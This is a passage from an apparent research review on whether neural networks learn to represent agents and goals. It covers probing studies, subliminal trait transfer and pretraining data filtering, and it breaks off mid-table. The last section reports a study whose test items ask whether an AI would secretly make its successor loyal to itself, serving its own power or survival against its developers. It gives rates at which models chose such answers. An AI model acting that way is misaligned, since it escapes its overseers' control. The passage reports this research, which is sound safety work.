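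This is grade 1 evidence, and it doesn't show which cue the models used. The animate actors looked like people and animals, and the others moved only after a visible push. The models had also learned from enormous amounts of human text, which probably included descriptions of Woodward's experiment. Showing the models a plain box that moves by itself would better test whether they respond to the movement.

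### Goals in moving shapes and real videos

Two studies from 2026 use stimuli without faces or bodies. For *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. In these animations, two shapes move around and push objects while helping, hindering or ignoring each other. People identified the shapes' goals, out of 36 possibilities, with 78% accuracy and the relationship between the shapes with 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro (a model from 2025) and a smaller network trained on the animations were much worse at identifying the goals.

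When two shapes pulled an object in opposite directions, the smaller network always got their relationship wrong, often classifying them as cooperating. The shapes moved together with the object whether they were cooperating or competing, so correlated motion was a poor guide to their goals. A hand-built program that simulated both the physics and the shapes' plans came closest to people overall. It also struggled with these contests, getting 59% of the goals right compared with 76% for people.

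Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to describe animations of two triangles. The triangles drift at random in some clips. In others, one triangle chases or follows the other, and in a third group, one coaxes, mocks or deceives the other. The models' descriptions of the random and chasing clips scored fairly close to those of typical adults. On the clips of coaxing, mocking or deceiving, the models averaged 2.31 out of 5 for mentioning intentions, compared with 4.3 for typical adults, and all nine models scored below the adult average.

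Zhang and colleagues gave the models 16 still frames from each clip, arranged in a grid, instead of the film. This leaves more than a second between frames and removes most of the changes of speed. Other language models scored the models' descriptions, whereas human raters had scored the adults'. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that these models can recognise a chase from a few stills but miss subtler intentions. It also relies on verbal descriptions, which were weak evidence of goal attribution even for Heider and Simmel's students.

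Real videos contain many more cues, but models still do much worse than people. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 8,000 questions about how things move and why people move them. The best model, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57%, while people averaged 91%. For 200 of the questions, Gu and colleagues added an easier one to check whether the model could see something it needed for the answer. Six of the seven models tested got 70 to 86% of these right, at least 32 points more than on the original questions, so they often failed the original question even when they could see what it asked about.

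Gu and colleagues also trained a small model on different subsets of their questions. Training on questions about intentions improved its score on intention questions by 7.3 points, and training only on questions about physical dynamics improved the same score by 4.3 points. The second gain may have come from general practice at answering video questions, or from the videos themselves, which still showed people acting, so it does not establish that the model learned about goals from physics.

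Recognising an intention is also easier than saying what would have happened if circumstances had been different. In *SocialReasonBench* (2026), GPT-4o, by then an old model, recognised intentions in 85% of cases but answered only 50% of counterfactual questions correctly. The counterfactual score is better evidence about agent representations than the intention score, because an agent differs from an object that follows a fixed path in how it responds to changed circumstances.

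*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models with 522 questions about things that people infer from a picture or video at a glance. In one, a person runs after a bus and then stops, and the viewer has to say why. The best of 25 models, GPT-6-astra, scored 54% overall and 46% on the social questions, while people scored 93% and 89%. Social questions were the hardest kind for 21 of the models, but scores are rising quickly. GPT-6-sol got 22% of the social questions right, and its successor, GPT-6.1-sol, got 36%.

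Guo and colleagues attribute 53% of the models' failures to perception, which seems to contradict Gu and colleagues. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. Guo and colleagues count misjudging which way someone is facing, or missing the decisive detail, as perceptual failures, but a model may miss a detail because it doesn't know which details matter to a person's goal. All these studies test grade 1. The social questions also cover roles and customs, so a model could fail many of them and still represent simple goals well.

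### What an equivalent of the physics result would look like

The best model for a study of agents is an experiment on physical objects. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) examines V-JEPA, a network that learns without text or labels by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts its own internal description of the hidden part instead of the exact pixels. With no further training, the researchers showed it pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and compared its prediction errors.

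The IntPhys test pairs possible videos with impossible ones, in which objects may vanish or change shape. V-JEPA had a larger prediction error for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. On two harder tests, the figures were 66% and 62%. Untrained networks of the same design were close to chance on IntPhys, so V-JEPA's expectations came from training. A version trained on only about a week of video was above chance.

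An equivalent study of agents could use the same kind of network and proceed like this:

1. Train the network only to predict video.
2. Show it a shape that repeatedly goes round a wall to reach one of two targets.
3. Remove the wall or swap the targets, and compare its prediction errors for the outcome that fits the goal and the one that repeats the old movement.
4. Repeat the test with an untrained network, and with a shape on an attached rod or a wall that never blocked the path.

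A larger error for the outcome that doesn't fit the goal, but only in the conditions where babies also react, would be strong grade 1 evidence. A failure would be harder to interpret. A smaller version of V-JEPA did not reliably outperform untrained networks on the tests of whether solid objects block each other. A network that doesn't expect walls to stop objects can't tell that a detour was necessary, so it could fail the barrier test for that reason alone.

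The total error can also be misleading. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked where in the picture V-JEPA networks made errors. For one network early in training, they compared the error over the whole picture with the error where the impossible event was visible. The two measures gave different verdicts for 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the network got the pair right only because of errors elsewhere in the picture. In a test about agents, the extra error should appear around the shape when it turns towards the wrong target.

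### Reading and changing an inferred goal

The strongest evidence comes from networks that learned to predict the actions of goal-seeking programs. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) recorded programs that had to visit coloured places in a set order while avoiding walls and places of other colours. Some recordings came from a simple grid and others from a simulated four-legged robot, the ant. They contained what each program observed and did, but not its goals. The layouts varied, so a goal such as "red, then blue" did not always lead to the same movements.

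The network trained on the grid is an example of grade 2. It only had to predict the next action and observation, but a linear probe could decode the program's current goal from the network's internal state. The probe's confidence rose as the program's movements provided more evidence, much like that of an observer who infers goals by inverse planning.

To test grade 3, Kobayashi and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and added a small adjustment to its internal state:

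new state = old state + U × old state

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a separate U, which is a table of numbers, for each goal. Switching on the U for red made the network produce the actions of a program heading for red. When they switched the tables on in the right order, the network completed longer tasks at a high success rate, with goals in orders that were not in its training. The same method worked for the ant.

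This falls just short of grade 3. The adjustments were learned from examples labelled with the correct goal, so they may control the network's movements without using the state that the probe reads. The two also worked best at different depths, with probes able to read the goal from the middle of the network to its end and adjustments working best in the middle. Similarly, changes to the first layer of the box-pushing networks steered them well, although probes were more accurate in later layers. A more direct test would move the state along the probe's weights, as in the example with two numbers, and check whether the predicted action changes to suit the new goal.

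The network also learned from the programs' own observations and actions, so it was more like an imitator than a baby watching a box. The same internal state could serve both to infer a recorded program's goal and to pursue that goal once researchers let the network act.

This work does not test grade 4. Kobayashi and colleagues trained separate networks for the grid and the ant, and they recorded actions only from things that had goals. To test for a general agent representation, they could train one network on both, along with objects that only drift or roll, and check whether a probe trained only on the grid could decode the ant's goal.

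## Whether data without people would teach a network about agents

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a network on recordings without words or people, and it came to encode the goals of the programs it had to predict. But everything that moved in those recordings had a goal, and the researchers rearranged the walls and the coloured places for each one. Most data without people are much messier. The experiments on babies suggest which patterns to look for, but it is still a conjecture that those patterns would affect a network in the same way.

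### Three kinds of data

Some non-human data come from physical processes in which nothing pursues a goal, such as weather or the orbits of planets. Other data come from non-human goal-seekers, such as the tracks of animals or the moves of game-playing programs. A third kind, such as records of share trades, traffic and chess games, comes from people with goals but contains no human language and shows no human bodies.

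All four cues have counterparts in each kind of data:

| Cue | Physical process | Non-human goal-seeker | Wordless trace of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Light takes the quickest path into water | A chess program picks a mate in two over a mate in five | A driver takes the fastest road home |
| Self-propulsion | A geyser erupts after hours of calm | A resting seal swims off against the current | A trader sells on a day without news |
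| Variation | A river cuts a new channel to the same sea | A fox returns to its den by different paths | A chess player wins similar endings by different moves |
| Contingency | The tide follows the moon | A flock turns when a hawk dives | A driver brakes when the car ahead does |

Chess moves have no real equivalent of self-propulsion, because the rules determine whose turn it is. Genomes don't have one either, but they do show variation (different mutations let adults digest milk in Europe and East Africa) and contingency (a flu virus's surface proteins change as its hosts become immune). Genomes are a borderline case because natural selection, the process that shaped them, only partly resembles a goal-seeker.

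The physical examples show that a network could encounter every cue in data that contains no agents. As with babies, the more informative evidence is what a mover does when circumstances change.

### A deer and a moved fence

Suppose a GPS collar records a deer that walks every evening from a wood to a pond 800 m due east. Halfway there, a 600 m fence crosses the direct line at right angles, with 300 m on each side. The shortest way round either end is

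2 × √(400² + 300²) = 1,000 m

The deer's track contains all four cues: the deer sets off from rest, takes a route of about 1,000 m, goes round the north end on some evenings and the south end on others, and turns back when a wolf that also wears a collar comes near.

A farmer then moves the fence 200 m north, so that its south end is 100 m from the direct line. The southern route shrinks to about 825 m and the northern one grows to about 1,281 m. A network that represents the pond as the deer's goal should predict the new southern route on the first evening, whereas one that has only learned the old tracks should split its prediction between the two old routes.

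We can measure a network's error in bits, as −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If the network that represents the goal gives the new route a probability of 0.8 and the other network gives it 0.05, their errors are 0.32 and 4.32 bits. Representing the goal therefore reduces the error by 4 bits on that walk. But if fences move on only one walk in 1,000, and the networks predict equally well on the other walks, the average reduction is 0.004 bits per walk, so training would favour representing the goal only weakly. If every walk had a different arrangement of fences, as in Kobayashi's recordings, the average reduction could be a thousand times larger.

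Even then, a network could predict the southern route without taking the pond into account, by using the rule "leave the wood towards the nearer end of the fence". The data could distinguish this rule from a goal only if they included evenings when the pond had dried up and the deer drank somewhere else.

### The argument and the objections to it

The case for expecting agent representations has four premises:

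1. Non-human data contain the patterns that serve as cues to agency.
2. A network that models a goal-seeker predicts such data better than one that doesn't.
3. Training finds that model.
4. The network uses what it finds as an agent representation.

Recordings may leave out patterns that exist in the world. If a deer's tracking collar reports its position once a day, a detour between two reports appears as only two points. Public records of share trades usually don't name the traders, so they mix the trades of thousands of people without showing which ones belong to the same person's plan.

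Modelling a goal-seeker may also bring no benefit, either because the movers have no goals or because circumstances hardly ever change.

The most serious objection is to the third premise. A network may instead learn local rules that predict the next step from the last few steps or the immediate surroundings, such as "an animal heading east usually keeps heading east". Training adjusts a network gradually, and each local rule improves many predictions straight away. Representing a goal improves predictions only once the network also has some representation of the obstacles and how to get round them. By then, the local rules may have already removed most of the prediction error.

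Finally, a network may learn a useful state that represents a place or a level of skill instead of an agent with a goal. The network might not use this state, or the state might work for deer but not for wolves or traders.

### Othello games that nobody tried to win

Othello networks are a good test of the second premise, because researchers can generate games in which the players have no goals. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

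In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games in which a computer had picked legal moves at random. The network received only lists of squares and had to predict the next square. Its top prediction broke the rules 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The error was still only 0.02% when they removed every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, so the network had not simply memorised games.

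In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to read the board from the network's internal state. Probes that sorted squares into black, white and empty were about 75% accurate, compared with 99.6% for probes that sorted them into "mine", "yours" and empty from the point of view of the player about to move. When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors in the set of legal moves. Without the change, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors against the same altered board.

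These players had no goals, so "mine" and "yours" did not refer to parties with opposing interests, as the words suggest. A simpler explanation for the distinction is that the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are sorted by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, so the network can use one set of calculations for both colours. Researchers chose these words, and a neutral pair such as "same" and "other" would describe the result just as well.

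Modelling the players' goals could not have helped this network, because it was trained on random legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains that networks trained this way learn to give every legal move the same probability, which is the best possible prediction for random moves. Each move in these games still changes what the other player can do next, so contingency in the data is not enough to make a model of goals useful.

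The Othello work also supports the objections about local regularities and unused representations. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, their network often computed the legal moves before it had encoded the whole board correctly. They suggest that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a single-layer network also encoded the board but did not use it to choose moves, whereas a four-layer network did.

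Later work has mostly refined this picture. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reported that seven different language models learned very similar features of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found that Othello networks tend to treat boards alike if they allow the same next moves, even when the boards themselves differ. It also tested networks on planetary orbits, which are purely physical data. The networks predicted the orbits well but did not apply Newton's law of gravity when the researchers adapted them to new tasks. Good predictions of animal tracks would therefore not prove that a network had found the animals' goals.

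### A destination without a goal

A network trained on taxi routes can represent where something is going even when that thing isn't trying to get there. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and used a computer to generate routes between them. The routes were either the shortest possible, the shortest after random changes to the street lengths, or random walks. A separate network trained on each kind learned to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. The street maps implied by the networks' own routes looked little like Manhattan, which seemed to show that none had learned the city's layout.

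Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the networks and overturned part of that conclusion. In the network trained on random walks, they could read off the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. Its odd routes came mainly from errors in tracking the taxi's position, not from a bad map. Prediction errors alone therefore can't show that a representation is missing.

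Beckmann and colleagues also found what they call a goal compass, an internal state that encodes the direction of the destination. When they set it to a direction, the taxi followed that direction for the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they removed it, the moves stayed legal but the taxi had much more trouble reaching distant destinations. The network uses the compass, so these results resemble the evidence from changing a goal inside a network.

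But random walks aren't aimed at anything, and the network doesn't have to infer the destination because it is part of the input. A simple case shows why a compass helps anyway. Suppose a walker takes each step left or right at random, and we know that after n more steps it will be d steps further right. Of those n steps, (n + d)/2 must go right, so

P(next step goes right) = (n + d) / 2n

If the walker has 20 steps left and will end up 8 steps ahead of its current position, the probability that its next step is forward is 28/40, or 0.7. The walker has no goal, but anyone who knows where it will end up can predict its next step better than chance.

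A network's representation of a destination is weak evidence of goal attribution unless it differs from what the network would learn about aimless movers. Random walks with known endpoints could serve as a control, as the rod did in Woodward's experiment.

### Networks trained on animal tracks

Animal tracks are a more natural test, because animals really do look for food, water and shelter. *MoveBench* (Kay, Bar and colleagues, 2026) contains 2.6 million GPS positions from more than 800 animals of 110 species, from elephant seals to jaguars. It tests how well four methods, three of which use neural networks, predict where an animal will be after an hour, 12 hours, a day or a week. The methods also receive information about the surroundings, such as vegetation and terrain.

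One benchmark was a correlated random walk, which draws each step's length and turning angle from typical values. It captures local regularities in how animals move but includes no destination or map. Most methods usually beat it when predicting later movements of animals in their training data, but most did not beat it consistently on new animals. A network called deepSSF was the best method on familiar animals and the worst on new ones, and Kay and colleagues conclude that it had learned features specific to individuals. None of the networks consistently beat a simple linear model either.

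These results fit the objection about local regularities, but they don't settle whether it is right. Animal movement is very unpredictable, so even a network that had identified an animal's goal might predict its next position only slightly better. Only MoveFormer used several past positions and learned from many studies at once, and it performed best on average across familiar and new animals. The other methods had much less opportunity to infer a goal from a track. Nobody probed any of the networks for goals, and the taxi networks show that a network can predict poorly despite having a good representation.

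The benchmark also has no test like the moved fence. Kay and colleagues say that predicting how animals respond to new roads is an important use of such forecasts, but they test the forecasts only on later periods and new individuals.

### The skill of chess players

Records of human chess games contain no words or bodies, but they show the moves of players who want to win. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network on 16 million online games, written as strings of characters, only to predict the next character. Using a linear probe, Karvonen could identify the contents of each square from the network's internal activity with 99.6% accuracy.

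Karvonen also tested whether the network represented the players' skill, which the game records given to it did not include. A probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 on the Elo scale, a standard measure of strength. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. The untrained network's result is well above chance, so part of the information was easy to extract from the moves even without training the network.

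To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen subtracted its average internal state in games between weaker players from its average state in games between stronger ones. He added the result, a skill vector, while the network played against Stockfish, a chess program, at its easiest setting:

| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
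| Normal position | 69.6% wins | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% wins | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves look like poor players' moves, so the network predicts more poor moves unless the vector corrects it.

This is the best evidence from wordless traces of people that a network represents something about whoever made the moves. Inverse planning models also include skill, as a number β that sets how reliably an agent picks the best action for its goal. But a network could estimate skill from local regularities, such as how often a player leaves pieces undefended, without representing what the player wants. Almost everyone in the database was trying to win, so the network had almost no examples of other goals to learn from. A better test would mix in games whose players were trying to lose. If a probe could identify those players early on, and changing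 the internal state it detected made the network start giving away its pieces, this would be evidence that the network represents goals.

Some later models do not have to infer skill. The network in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) receives both players' ratings at the start of each game, so its ability to play at different levels is weak evidence of what it would learn from moves alone.

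Traffic data pose a similar problem. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to read a driving network's predictions about surrounding vehicles. A network could make many such predictions from a car's speed and lane, without representing where the driver wants to go.

### Objects that come alive in stories

Language models are a useful comparison because their training data are full of descriptions of people and their goals. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) tested whether models can treat an object as alive when a story describes it that way. The study used models that are now old, such as GPT-2 and the first LLaMA, and measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gives to a word.

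In one set of stories, a nurse comforts either a sailor or an oar after a boating accident. The word "oar" was much more surprising than "sailor" at first, but by the third mention the difference had nearly disappeared. This could be because the word had already appeared, so Hanna and colleagues ran a second test with words that had not. In one story, a diamond tells a girl that it likes to eat erasers and sing songs, and is then described as either "foolish" or "valuable". Without the story, the models favoured adjectives that suit objects, such as "valuable", but with it, the larger models favoured adjectives that suit living things in over 90% of the stories.

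The models therefore adjust to what a diamond is like in a particular story, rather than only associating diamonds with words for objects. However, the test concerns animacy, not goals, since a model can call a diamond foolish without predicting what it will do next. The models had also learned from human text, which includes fairy tales about talking objects. GPS tracks contain nothing that corresponds to the word "said", so a network trained on them would have to use movement to discover the distinction between animate and inanimate things.

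### Number lists that pass on a preference

Subliminal learning might suggest that networks can learn about agents from almost any data. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. The researchers told a language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the model, the student, on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The lists did not mention cats, and the researchers had filtered them. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the format filter removed 23 to 38% of the number data.

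The student's behavior may not show that it learned about an agent from data without people. It could have inferred what kind of author would write such numbers and then behaved like that author, but a much simpler mechanism would produce the same result.

A tiny network could have two adjustable numbers, a and b, that both start at zero. Its output on number lists is a + b, and its liking for cats is a. Instructing the teacher to love cats raises its a to 1, so its output on number lists also becomes 1. The student starts from zero and learns to match that output. Training changes a and b equally, because they affect the output equally, and stops when both are 0.5. The student's liking for cats has then risen from 0 to 0.5, although the student has no representation of a teacher or of anyone who loves cats.

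If a network had a third number, c, and its output on number lists were b + c, the same training would leave a at zero, so its liking for cats would not change. This fits what *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* notes, that Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a mechanism of this type, in which the student learns the steering vector that the instruction produced in the teacher. A steering vector is a fixed shift in a network's internal state, like Karvonen's skill vector. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that students sometimes pick up a different trait more strongly than the teacher's. This is easier to explain if training on the numbers shifts several preferences at once than if the student correctly inferred what the teacher liked.

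Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* mentions a study in which ordinary text passed a trait between different types of network. My two-number example can't explain that result.

 Text gives a student far more to go on than numbers do, so that result may have a different cause.

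Even if a student inferred something about the author of the numbers, it would rely on what it had already learned about cats and cat-lovers from human text. So the experiments can't show what number lists would teach a network trained on nothing else.

### Whether anyone has varied the cues

No known study has trained networks on data sets that differ only in their cues to agency and then tested them for agent representations. A few studies come close, mostly because they changed one property of the data for a different purpose.

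Kobayashi and colleagues varied efficiency by replacing some of the programs' moves with random ones before training. They report that the network's representation of goals was robust to this change. Their measure was whether adjustments for single goals could be combined to complete new tasks, rather than whether a probe could still read the goal. The programs also went back to pursuing their goals after each random move, so the result suggests that the moves needn't be perfectly efficient, but not that a network could learn to represent goals without any efficiency.

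The taxi networks provide a larger contrast, because some learned from efficient routes and one from random walks. Beckmann and colleagues compared how accurately the compass steered each network. They also ran a test that forced the taxi to take the least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time, until it had only just enough moves left to reach its destination:

| Routes in the training data | Steering error of the compass | Reached the destination after detours |
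|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Shortest after random changes to street lengths | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 18.1° | 63.1% |

All three networks learned a compass, so efficient routes were not necessary for that. Only the network trained on random walks handled detours well. This resembles the finding that babies attributed a goal to a box only when it varied its route, but the resemblance may be superficial. Random walks cover more of the city, and there were 91 million of them, compared with 31 million and 2.9 million routes in the other data sets. The network trained on the shortest routes was also much smaller.

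*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), an early study of networks that learn by watching others, used groups of movers that acted at random but had individual habits, which were stronger in some groups than in others. The observer network learned to make predictions suited to the group it had watched. This shows that the statistics of the data shape what a network predicts about a new mover, though the movers in this experiment had no goals. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) summarises other experiments in which the same kind of network inferred goals and, to some extent, false beliefs. A recent successor, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), selects its networks by how well they identify goals, so it doesn't test whether this ability would emerge from prediction alone.

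Two experiments by Treger and Ullman offer the closest comparison for self-propulsion. Their network without labels scored 58% on the target-switch task after training on 640 sequences. When they added frames that showed whether the actor could move by itself, a network trained on as many sequences scored about 60%. The cue seems to have made little difference with so little data, but the second network trained for fewer rounds. The earlier frames also showed how the actor behaved, so the new ones added no essential information.

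Li and colleagues trained one Othello network on random games, in which the players had no goals, and another on championship games. The first network's predictions depended almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal, while the championship network's also depended on many other squares, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy. But the championship network was trained on only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the first, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Its reliance on some of the other squares may therefore reflect poor learning of the rules, so the comparison can't show how much the players' goals contributed.

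## What filtering training data has been shown to change

Researchers have apparently not deliberately varied the cues to agency in training data, but they do remove other things from it. Some filters remove dangerous knowledge, such as facts that would help someone build a biological weapon. Others remove text about AI systems, in case a language model learns to misbehave from stories about machines that turn on their makers. A filter for agents would remove far more text, because it would have to catch mentions of anything that pursues a goal, including foxes, chess players and characters in novels.

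### How a filter works

The simplest filter is a word list. A program searches each document for the listed terms and removes the document if it finds enough of them. This is cheap, but a word list can't tell whether "virus" refers to influenza or to computer security. A classifier, usually a small network trained on labelled examples, takes the surrounding words into account. It gives each document a score, and the filter removes every document that scores above a threshold. Two numbers describe how well a filter works:

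- recall = share of the target material that the filter removes
- precision = share of the removed material that really was target material

Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are about the target. A filter that removes 10,000 documents, including 950 of those 1,000, has a recall of 95% but a precision of 9.5%. Lowering the filter's threshold for removal usually raises recall and lowers precision. Designers of safety filters tend to accept low precision because they would rather lose some harmless text than let dangerous text through.

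Removing a whole document because of one problem paragraph discards the rest of its text, and filtering by document misses short passages in documents that look harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, which picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they instead filter tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one version, the unwanted tokens stay in the text, but the network isn't trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder, so the network never sees them.

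All these filters detect a topic, which is not quite what their designers want to remove. Rathi and Radford point out that a classifier for medical text could miss text that improves a network's medical ability without being about medicine. Subliminal learning is an extreme case, in which number lists that never mention cats can pass on a liking for cats. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) adds that examples that are harmless in their original context can make a network behave badly, so checking examples one at a time may not be enough.

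A classifier can also do well on labelled examples and badly on real data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several classifiers in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. A large language model with written instructions about what to flag did best on their test documents. But when they used it to check a smaller classifier's choices, the resulting filter slightly increased the harmful knowledge it was supposed to reduce. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages.

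### Removing dangerous knowledge

Chen and colleagues used the smaller classifier alone to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained one network on the filtered data and another on the same amount of unfiltered data, then gave both a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the network knew beyond chance:

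(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores on harmless subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly. The reduction in harmful knowledge is real but modest in absolute terms, partly because the unfiltered network had little of it to begin with. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did test this in *Deep Ignorance* (2026). They trained several networks of 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 550 billion tokens each. To build their word list, they had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 scientific papers. They treated any document with two or more of these terms as suspect, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The strictest filter removed every suspect document. A milder one did the same in the main stage, but in a short final stage it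 used a classifier to keep suspect documents that were probably harmless.

The filtered networks did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about biology used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Filtering left their general abilities about the same, although *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which led the work, mentions a slight drop in general knowledge with the strictest filter.

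O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered networks on the relevant papers. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered networks still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers apply to a finished network, typically fail within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text undid one of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered networks.

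O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training to resist, and expect that an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that these networks relearn slowly because of the missing information. Filtering also did little to stop a network from using facts in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a summary of the relevant paper with each question, the filtered networks did nearly as well as the unfiltered one, so they could still reason with facts that had been filtered out of their training data.

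Rathi and Radford trained networks with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured the effect of filtering by how much computing an unfiltered network would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest network, the stricter kind of token filtering was equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of more than 7,000, and document filtering by a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with the size of the network.

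They also flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text can make up for a poor classifier, but it makes the network somewhat worse at everything else.

Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The probes worked almost as well on filtered networks as on unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the networks got bigger. They suggest that a filtered network can separate the kinds of token it has learned about from the kinds it hasn't. The probes were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease in the filtered networks, so filtering had removed much of the detail within medicine but kept the boundary between medicine and everything else.

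Filtering can also change networks that learn from non-human data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained networks to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. They could remove viral proteins without a word list because a database records which organism each protein comes from. As the networks grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones got much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered ones made only 36% of that improvement, though they made 99% of the unfiltered networks' improvement on other proteins. Retraining on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost about $80 in computing even for the largest network.

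Filters seem less reliable when they target behaviour than when they target facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which networks trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. They suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can find, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge. This is a guess made to reconcile conflicting results, but it is a reason not to assume that filtering will work equally well for facts and behaviour.

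### Removing talk about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether language models behave worse because they were trained on text about AI systems that behave badly. A model trained on many stories about scheming machines might, when told that it is an AI, predict that it will scheme too. They call a choice misaligned if it serves the AI's own power or survival against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

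They used the same size of network as O'Brien and colleagues, whose unfiltered network was the starting point for the baseline. They used a word list to filter out documents. Some terms were enough on their own, such as "OpenAI", "LLM" or "HAL 9000", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Otherwise, a document had to contain both a term for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous".

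Tice and colleagues wanted the list to catch all 230 documents in a labelled sample that showed AI or another non-human intelligence in conflict with people, while flagging less than a tenth of the training data. It flagged 9.3% of the data in the main stage of training and 7.9% in the final stage. They replaced the removed documents with repeats of others so that every network trained on the same amount of data. The list had low precision by design. For example, it caught a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course, followed by a remark about what would happen if humans shared the planet with an equally intelligent species.

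Other networks trained on unfiltered data plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. One network's invented documents showed AI systems behaving well when faced with a temptation, and another's showed them giving in.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In a typical question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. A language model wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents described situations like those in these questions. Tice and colleagues held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, by writing no documents to match them.

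They tested each network before and after further training as an assistant, which used example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each network chose the misaligned answer, in per cent. In the later test, the prompt also told the network that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant:

| Training data | Article questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Article questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
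|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Unfiltered, with good examples | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Filtered, with good examples | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |

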